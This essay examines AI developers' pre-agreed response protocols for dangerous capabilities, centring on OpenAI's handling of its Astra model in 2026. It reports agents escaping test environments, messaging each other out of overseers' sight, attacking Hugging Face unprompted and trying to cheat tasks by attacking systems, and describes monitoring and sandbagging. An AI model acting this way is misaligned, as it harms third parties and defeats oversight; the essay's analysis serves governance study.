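# Pre-agreed response protocols for dangerous AI capabilities, and when they fail

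## What is a response protocol, and what counts as keeping one?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Critical is the top level on the company's own danger scale. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

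A response protocol is a written statement, made in advance, of what an organisation will do if it makes a specified discovery. Astronomers have one for a signal from another civilisation, governments have one for disease outbreaks, and security researchers have deadlines for publishing software flaws. In AI, most protocols are part of frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers link levels of capability to safeguards. OpenAI first wrote down a protocol in December 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy. The main argument for writing protocols early is that they let developers respond faster. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams urged developers to decide what should trigger action, and who has the authority to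 act, before anything goes wrong.

### How developers look for a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into hardened computer systems unaided or helping someone make a biological weapon. Definitions of severe harm vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York set it far lower in their AI laws, at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than a billion dollars lost. Many of these capabilities are also useful. For example, a model that can find flaws in a browser can help the engineers who patch it.

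The search usually starts with automated tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI decides in advance what score counts as a warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind similarly sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it gets to the dangerous level. After the automated tests come slower and more expensive trials, in which specialists work on the problem with the model's help or run laboratory studies. Outside groups sometimes take part. METR, for example, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,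 Meta and Amazon.

A threshold describes what a model could do in the world, but a test measures only a stand-in for that, and the result can be too low or too high. Testers may underestimate a model because better prompts, better tools or a little extra training would have raised its score, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. A model may also do worse on purpose when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A score may be too high because the answers were in the model's training data.

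Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a dangerous capability. A good test might flag 9 of them, but also 9 of the 90 harmless models, so half of its 18 alarms would be false. If the developer lowers the alarm threshold to catch the remaining dangerous model, it will get even more false alarms. A developer that waits for certainty before starting its protocol will therefore often act too late, while one that acts on every alarm will stop a good deal of harmless work. OpenAI leaned towards caution in December 2025, when it told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach "high", the level below critical.

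### The six steps

A complete protocol has a trigger, verification, notification, a hold, public disclosure and an exit condition. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is detailed enough to show how each works and where each can fail.

The trigger, which the developer defines, is the finding that brings the protocol into force. OpenAI defines its cyber triggers by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply Google's definition properly, someone would have to estimate the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does, multiply the three, and repeat the calculation for a world without the model. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's "high" line without crossing Google's, and that outsiders can rarely check whether a model has crossed either line, since companies often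 rely on private tests. Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while many developers compare a new model with models already on the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing with existing models can make a steady rise in danger look acceptable, because each model is only a little more dangerous than the last.

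The response under OpenAI's framework depends on the exact wording used to describe a model's capabilities. A model that "reaches" the critical level requires safeguards during development. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards. If automated tests suggest that a model "may possess" critical capabilities, OpenAI's internal advisory group can choose to ask for deeper tests. The framework does not include "cannot rule out" as a trigger for any response.

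Verification means checking the finding. At OpenAI, this is the job of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel appointed by the company's leadership. The panel reads a report of the test results, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. It uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" and has no deadline. Outside testers take part when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and they are "available and feasible". *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days after the first announcement about Astra, said that OpenAI now believed the model met the critical threshold.

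Notification means telling a named outside body within a set time. OpenAI's framework names no recipient and sets no deadline. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a fuller version, in which whoever finds the capability reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, and the coordinator passes serious reports to "defenders", the agencies able to act on them, before the public hears. The experts interviewed for that proposal complained, many of them unprompted, that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability if they stay silent, or too little, for fear that a report would fall outside legal protection.

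A hold stops or delays training, internal use or release. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting release and eight contain conditions for halting development. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The vaguest wording concerns the standard that safeguards must meet. OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The extent of a hold can also vary. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones went ahead, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

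OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", with redactions where it sees a need. It makes no such promise for unreleased models, so it can choose whether and when to disclose what it finds in them. Some delay can be reasonable, because defenders need time to fix things before attackers learn what has become possible. The 2024 proposal puts private warning first for this reason.

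The last part of a protocol is the exit condition, which sets out what must be true before work can resume. It tends to be the least detailed part. Microsoft's policy, as quoted by METR, is to pause until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". OpenAI's is to halt development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a critical standard. Read literally, that halt ends when the company has written the standard down, although a separate rule still requires safeguards that work. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted a firmer condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

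### A capability is not an incident

Discovering that a model could do harm is different from discovering that it has done harm. OpenAI made both kinds of discovery in the summer of 2026. Besides the finding about Astra, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment during internal cyber evaluations and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI described the incident and the Astra finding as separate developments.

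Compliance is harder to judge for capability findings than for incidents. An incident has a date and often a victim who can complain, whereas a capability finding may exist only in a spreadsheet inside the company, and if the company ignores it, outsiders may never know. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and set itself a limit of six business days for publishing simple cases and twelve for those needing a minor investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI's deadlines cover misbehaviour by models, but not announcements that a model has become dangerous.

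Incidents and capability findings can overlap, because an incident can be the first good evidence of a capability, and testing for a capability can cause an incident. Testers often lower a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and in August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. When a company halts work after both an incident and a capability finding, identifying which protocol it was following takes some care.

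### Grading what happened

Six grades cover the possible outcomes. The examples are invented.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under pressure | The trigger occurred, the prescribed action was costly, and the organisation took it on time under the text then in force | A developer delays its main product by four months while a rival launches |
| Kept when it cost little | The organisation did as it had promised and gave up almost nothing | A developer withholds a model it had already decided not to sell |
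| Kept late or in part | The organisation missed a deadline or skipped a step | A developer holds the release but tells the regulator nine days late |
| Changed before it applied | The organisation rewrote or reinterpreted the rule shortly before, or when, it would have required the costly action | A week before launch, a developer moves its threshold to just above the new model's score |
| Broken | The trigger occurred, the rule stood, and the organisation did not follow it | A developer crosses its own threshold and releases on schedule without the safeguards |
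| Never tested | The trigger has not occurred | A developer promises to stop training if a model copies itself to outside servers, and no model has |

One protocol can earn different grades for different steps if, for example, a developer keeps a hold but sends a notification late. The grades also depend on which text was in force. OpenAI has at least two, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of which covers risks as Californian and European law define them. Changing a rule is not wrong in itself. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise its framework before any model reached the critical level. The grade "changed before it applied" records only the timing of a change, not whether it was an evasion or an honest correction, which is usually harder to judge.

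Cost carries so much weight in the grading because developers are likely to keep a cheap promise whether or not they meant it. Suppose a committed developer would take a cheap precaution 99 times in 100 and an uncommitted one 95 times. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer was committed should raise that to about 51% after seeing it take the precaution. If the precaution were expensive, and the committed developer took it 80 times in 100 and the uncommitted one only 10, the observer should move from 50% to 89%. These figures are also made up, but the gap between them is why one expensive delay can be stronger evidence than a long run of easy compliance. Real costs include late launches, idle staff and computing power. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. A company that announces its own caution also gets some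 credit for it, which has to be subtracted from the cost. OpenAI gave the Astra news to a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The evidence also has a selection problem. A developer that finds something worrying, quietly stops and fixes it may leave no public trace. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after limited use turned up failures that existing tests had missed. Outsiders know about that pause only because OpenAI chose to write about it. Quiet violations also stay hidden. The public record is weighted towards restraint that companies wanted people to see and failures that somebody else exposed, and there is no good way to tell whether unreported restraint or unreported violations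 are more common. A simple tally of protocols kept and broken therefore means little. A protocol may also count as "never tested" because the developer tests its models too weakly to set off its own trigger.

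## What have AI companies promised to do when a model crosses a danger threshold?

Most of these promises take the same form: if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place before Z. Policy researchers call this an if-then commitment. For example, a company might promise that if a model can break into well-defended computers unaided, a monitoring system that catches misuse will be in place before the company releases the model publicly, lets its own staff use it widely or trains it further. Part of the appeal is that developers can make the same promise even if one expects X next spring and another thinks it is twenty years off. Neither gives anything up until a model can do X, which is also why making the promise is weak evidence that a developer will keep it.

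### How the form spread

In July 2023, OpenAI and several other developers made voluntary safety commitments. METR proposed that developers go further and adopt "responsible scaling policies", which tie safeguards to capabilities, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In an October report to the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) described its own framework, which it was still developing. It published the framework on 18 December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer to publish one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

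In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, defining the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below that level. This promise is very strong as written, but each company sets its own level and judges whether a model has reached it, and the commitments carry no penalty.

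By late 2025, METR's list included policies from twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese company was on the list. The missing companies included Zhipu AI, which had signed at Seoul, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest models that anyone can download. France's Mistral, another Seoul signatory, was also missing. These gaps matter for the companies that do have policies, because several arguments for relaxing a safeguard are based on what a less careful rival has already released.

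### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

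A model is Critical if it can, with no human help, find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High definition vague and the Critical one extremely demanding. It also objects to the word "automating", since a model might make human hackers far more dangerous well before it could replace them.

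A High cyber model needs tighter security while OpenAI develops it, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard. The same rule covers the other two areas. One way to reach Critical in self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

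OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a long appendix of possible safeguards, but all of them are for models at the High threshold. The framework therefore contains no safeguard standard for Critical models. OpenAI left that standard for later and may end up writing it during a halt, when the company would have the most to gain from an easy one.

### Who decides

If a new model does well on OpenAI's automated cyber tests, for example, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguard is meant to block each route to harm, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower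 release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing risk.

The chief executive or his delegate then accepts or rejects the advice. The group's members serve one-year terms, which the company's leadership can renew. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris summit, that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under the framework, the committee can also review decisions and demand reports.

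The board is the only part of this chain that can stop a determined chief executive, so it matters how much the board knows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to send the board a monthly report and the relevant documents automatically. In 2025 OpenAI promised only "visibility into processes", plus whatever the committee requests. It also dropped a promise to consult the board when choosing the group's members. The 2023 version also said that reports and decisions would be visible inside the company, with redactions where needed. Under the 2025 version, employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.

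### Did the 2023 version ban work on a critical model?

In 2023 OpenAI gave each model two risk scores, one before mitigation and one after. It could release a model only if the second score was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. So a model that was critical before mitigation could continue training if safeguards brought it down to high, and could be released if they brought it down to medium. If the model stayed critical, work to make it safer could continue, but work to make it more capable could continue only if OpenAI could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe.

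A worked example in the 2023 document closely resembles what happened with Astra. In the example, staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that the next model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, once it finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree. OpenAI stops training that model until mitigations can keep its risk at high or below, and tightens security against theft. Staff test the model every month, and an outside auditor confirms the result before any training that would take the model to critical, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

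Under OpenAI's 2023 baselines, work could resume only when tests showed that the risk had fallen. The 2025 rule uses the blunter word "halt", but the halt ends once a standard has been written. The 2025 text would be much weaker than the 2023 one without its separate requirement for working safeguards during development. The 2025 rule also covers models forecast to reach Critical, so OpenAI kept the early trigger.

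OpenAI abandoned the second score because it considered re-running the capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach", and it was probably right. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous requests, but that reveals little about what happens when an attacker gets around the refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. Outsiders could in principle have checked the old requirement of a "high or below" score, but deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk takes judgment.

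OpenAI also made its definition of Critical more cautious. In 2023, a model met the zero-day test for Critical only if it could attack "all software projects", a standard hardly any model would ever have met. By 2025, being able to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" was enough, and OpenAI used this wording when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have had to rely on the other test, devising new attacks from a broad goal, which barely changed.

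OpenAI also weakened other protections. In 2023 it said that independent third parties would audit its test results, but in 2025 it left outside testing to its own discretion. It "deprioritized" the safety drills that the 2023 text recommended at least once a year, preferring continuous testing of its safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The 2023 framework had defined critical persuasion as the power to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, but OpenAI now said that the problem did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to respond too, but thought that this did not excuse OpenAI.

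The 2025 revision was mixed, and even its critics saw improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text clearly better organised, and much better because it covered models that misbehave inside the company. But it also called the text "totally inadequate" overall, and not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance.

OpenAI's other policy, the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words as Critical. The framework says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out, the same reasoning it later applied to Astra. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But the framework mainly covers publicly released models and some internal uses, so it adds little for a model still in training.

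### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind has revised its policy more often than OpenAI has, and its *Frontier safety* page lists versions from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The policy is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes extra precautions. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

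Google sets alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. An alert leads to a broader assessment, in which staff identify the risks, analyse what the model can do and explicitly decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development. This is a sensible precaution if capabilities can jump between tests.

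Google DeepMind requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. Much depends on who sits on that body and how free its members are to refuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the policy's new capability levels and stricter security standard, but calls the governance section thin and says the whole policy still relies on internal judgment.

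### If a rival goes first

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its 2023 text allowing it to lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing that they are.

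OpenAI's reason is that once another company has released a dangerous model, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger. As an invented example, suppose that a rival's model without safeguards leads to 1,000 serious attacks a year, and that OpenAI's model would add 5 with full safeguards or 20 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would raise the total by about 1.5%, which OpenAI could plausibly say is not a meaningful increase. If the rival had released nothing, the same decision would have quadrupled the number of attacks, even though the increase is 15 attacks in both cases. If another company then makes the same calculation, it will start from a higher total, so 15 more attacks will be an even smaller percentage increase.

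The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival does not help much if the rival has none, because nearly any safeguard would then be stronger. The news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) attributed the clause to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI presented its conditions as a way "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The public announcement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because a company that wants to relax its safeguards would have to say so publicly.

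OpenAI may also be able to lower its standard for safeguards after a rival's release without anyone outside the company finding out. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers, among other things, the risk already created by other companies' models. OpenAI does not explain whether a more lenient decision for this reason would count as an adjustment that it must announce.

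Google has a similar worry about model theft. Its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them, ConductAtlas reports, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model can steal a similar one elsewhere. That is true and doesn't in itself justify doing less, but it could become an argument for waiting until everyone else acts.

### Judging oneself, and changing the rules

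OpenAI and Google DeepMind both decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI justifies this by saying that test scores are only indications, so someone has to weigh them against everything else known about the model, including how good the tests were. The people best placed to do that usually work at the company, but they also work for the people who want to launch the model. At OpenAI, the same executives choose the advisers and decide whether to take their advice.

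Outsiders can see little of this, as a dispute in August 2026 showed. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned the testing to a named Preparedness team and described its duties at length, but the 2025 version mentions only "our team". The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The 2025 framework does not require OpenAI to keep such a team or to tell the public if it closes one.

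Every framework can also change. OpenAI calls its own a "living document" and says it will review it at least once a year, with leadership making the final decision on any amendment. Allowing changes is reasonable because the early risk levels were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and OpenAI itself called its levels "speculative" in 2023. Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for allowing changes. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this and said that OpenAI was revising its framework.

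But companies have the same freedom when a rule becomes burdensome. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the document as dating from 2023, which is fair for the basic idea of critical thresholds but not for the rules attached to them. The plan OpenAI announced would increase protection by adding monitoring, alignment and containment requirements across training. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026.

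Public disclosure is the main check on such changes, and it can come late. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new wording, and explain the change three weeks later. The Preparedness Framework sets no such deadline.

| Policy | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Way out |
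|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Mitigations cannot keep risk below the company's chosen level | Do not develop or deploy the model | The company | Voluntary; the company chooses the level |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Model reaches critical risk, or staff forecast that it will | Bring risk down to high or below before adding capability | Chief executive or delegate; board can overrule | Safety work continues; the company can amend the text |
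| OpenAI, April 2025, High cyber | Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Secure the model in development; add safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; board can reverse | Rival clause; no stated level of assurance; the company can amend the text |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical cyber | Model attacks many hardened systems unaided, or devises and executes new attacks from a broad goal | Halt development until a Critical standard exists; keep safeguards in place during development | As for High | As for High; the company writes the standard that ends the halt |
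| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level | Do not deploy without further mitigation | As for High | The company judges what is acceptable; limited cover for unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level; early-warning tests sound the alarm sooner | Mitigate the risk and approve a safety case before broad release | Internal governance body | The company judges what is acceptable and can amend the text |

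## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its top danger level?

OpenAI's rule for Critical models first applied in August 2026, when the company decided that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI was already dealing with a break-in by some of its other models. Over the next two months it held back work several times, sometimes because of what Astra could do and sometimes because of what the other models had done. Many accounts don't separate these reasons.

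### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents, which are running copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks, got around the limits on their test environments, reached the internet and left each other messages on an improvised message board. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations.

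One of these evaluations was a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that were stuck searched outside systems for answers and broke into Hugging Face. METR's independent review found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. By the next day, OpenAI had traced the attack to its models, and it told the public on 21 July.

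The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol also took part, but Astra did not. A week after the first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI immediately began its first hold of the summer. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided case by case which runs could restart. It also restricted access to the research model and briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require this hold, because it ties halts to capability levels and OpenAI had not rated either model Critical. OpenAI said the new controls slowed its research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026)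 cites expert estimates that the computing used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million. The lost research time probably cost more than that.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI was already slowing down its research when the Astra results arrived. Staff described the hack at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, on 5 August, two days before the Astra announcement on 7 August. Axios reported that one of them, Michael Dalton, said that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

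The hold on Astra covered only work that fell short of the stricter security rules. On 18 August a "significant number" of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety work first in the queue. OpenAI acted before the framework clearly required it to, because "cannot rule out" is not one of the framework's triggers, although Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. If Astra had been rated Critical that night, the framework would have required OpenAI to stop development altogether, which is more than it did.

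Of the measures OpenAI took that summer, its monitoring changes are the easiest to trace to a capability finding. OpenAI said on 18 August that it now monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at Sol's level or above. After the 7 August finding, it extended monitoring of Astra to every use of the model with tools.

The monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing power and inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm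 is false. This is itself a small response protocol, and it is better than the framework in one respect, because it has a deadline and the default is to stop.

The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. Unlike the burden of a pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

### When did the first training pause begin?

On 18 August OpenAI also revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not say when the pause began, and published accounts disagree about the cause. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in. Forkast wrote that the pause followed the 7 August finding and that an internal risk threshold had triggered it.

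OpenAI's own explanations varied too. Its 18 August post gave both reasons. The same day, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reported. Eight days later it listed delayed training runs among its responses to the Hugging Face incident, and on 1 September it wrote that the two-week pause had come after the incident.

The break-in is much more likely to have caused the two-week pause than OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. By 18 August, OpenAI was writing about the pause in the past tense. If the pause had finished by then, it must have begun by 4 August, but OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August. The pause almost certainly began no earlier than 19 July, when OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity. Forkast's version cannot be right about the two-week pause unless OpenAI was describing one that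 had not yet ended.

It is harder to say what led OpenAI to hold its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. The hold lasted until 28 August, while OpenAI raised its security standards and gathered evidence from smaller runs that its models were behaving as intended. Both the break-in and the Astra finding were good reasons for the hold, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave what was strictly a third reason. He said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

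Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the letter, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. The letter probably influenced how OpenAI presented its decision, which it called "pacing model development", but there is little evidence that it caused the pause.

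OpenAI said that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It was preparing for an expected stock market listing at the time, and its main rival, Anthropic, had said days earlier that it did not need to pause. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

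### Astra is rated Critical

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this version while producing much less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by specialists, Astra also built a complete attack on a hardened browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

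These results are impressive, but the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and the announcement described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had promised on 7 August to test Astra with government agencies and selected safety organisations, but it named none that had confirmed the rating. It also did not mention its Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the panel that is supposed to make this decision had made it. Still, OpenAI could have tried to avoid the Critical rating by arguing that Astra was only High, and it did not.

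By then, the rating was much less of a burden to OpenAI than it would have been in early August. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. It also said that safeguards for such a model must robustly prevent attackers from using it against hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. These requirements were the closest the announcement came to the Critical standard that the framework had left unwritten.

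On a single day, OpenAI published the rating, a description of the standard and its verdict that Astra met the standard. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The halt prescribed by the framework lasted no time if counted from the formal rating. If counted from 7 August, it lasted three weeks for the largest run and somewhat longer for a few small experiments, and it never applied to Astra work that met the new security rules. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had done the waiting in advance. But if a halt ends when the company has written a standard, the company can easily satisfy the requirement by writing the standard before it confirms the rating.

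The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to drop its refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers of protection still had to catch the roughly one request in twelve that got past Astra. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models nearly impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that both figures came from test conditions without the usual cyber safeguards.

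### Release after 27 days

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue scheme.

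The access limits did follow from the capability finding, and the framework required some safeguards before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. The effect on OpenAI itself is harder to estimate. It said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had never announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the delay lasted days or weeks.

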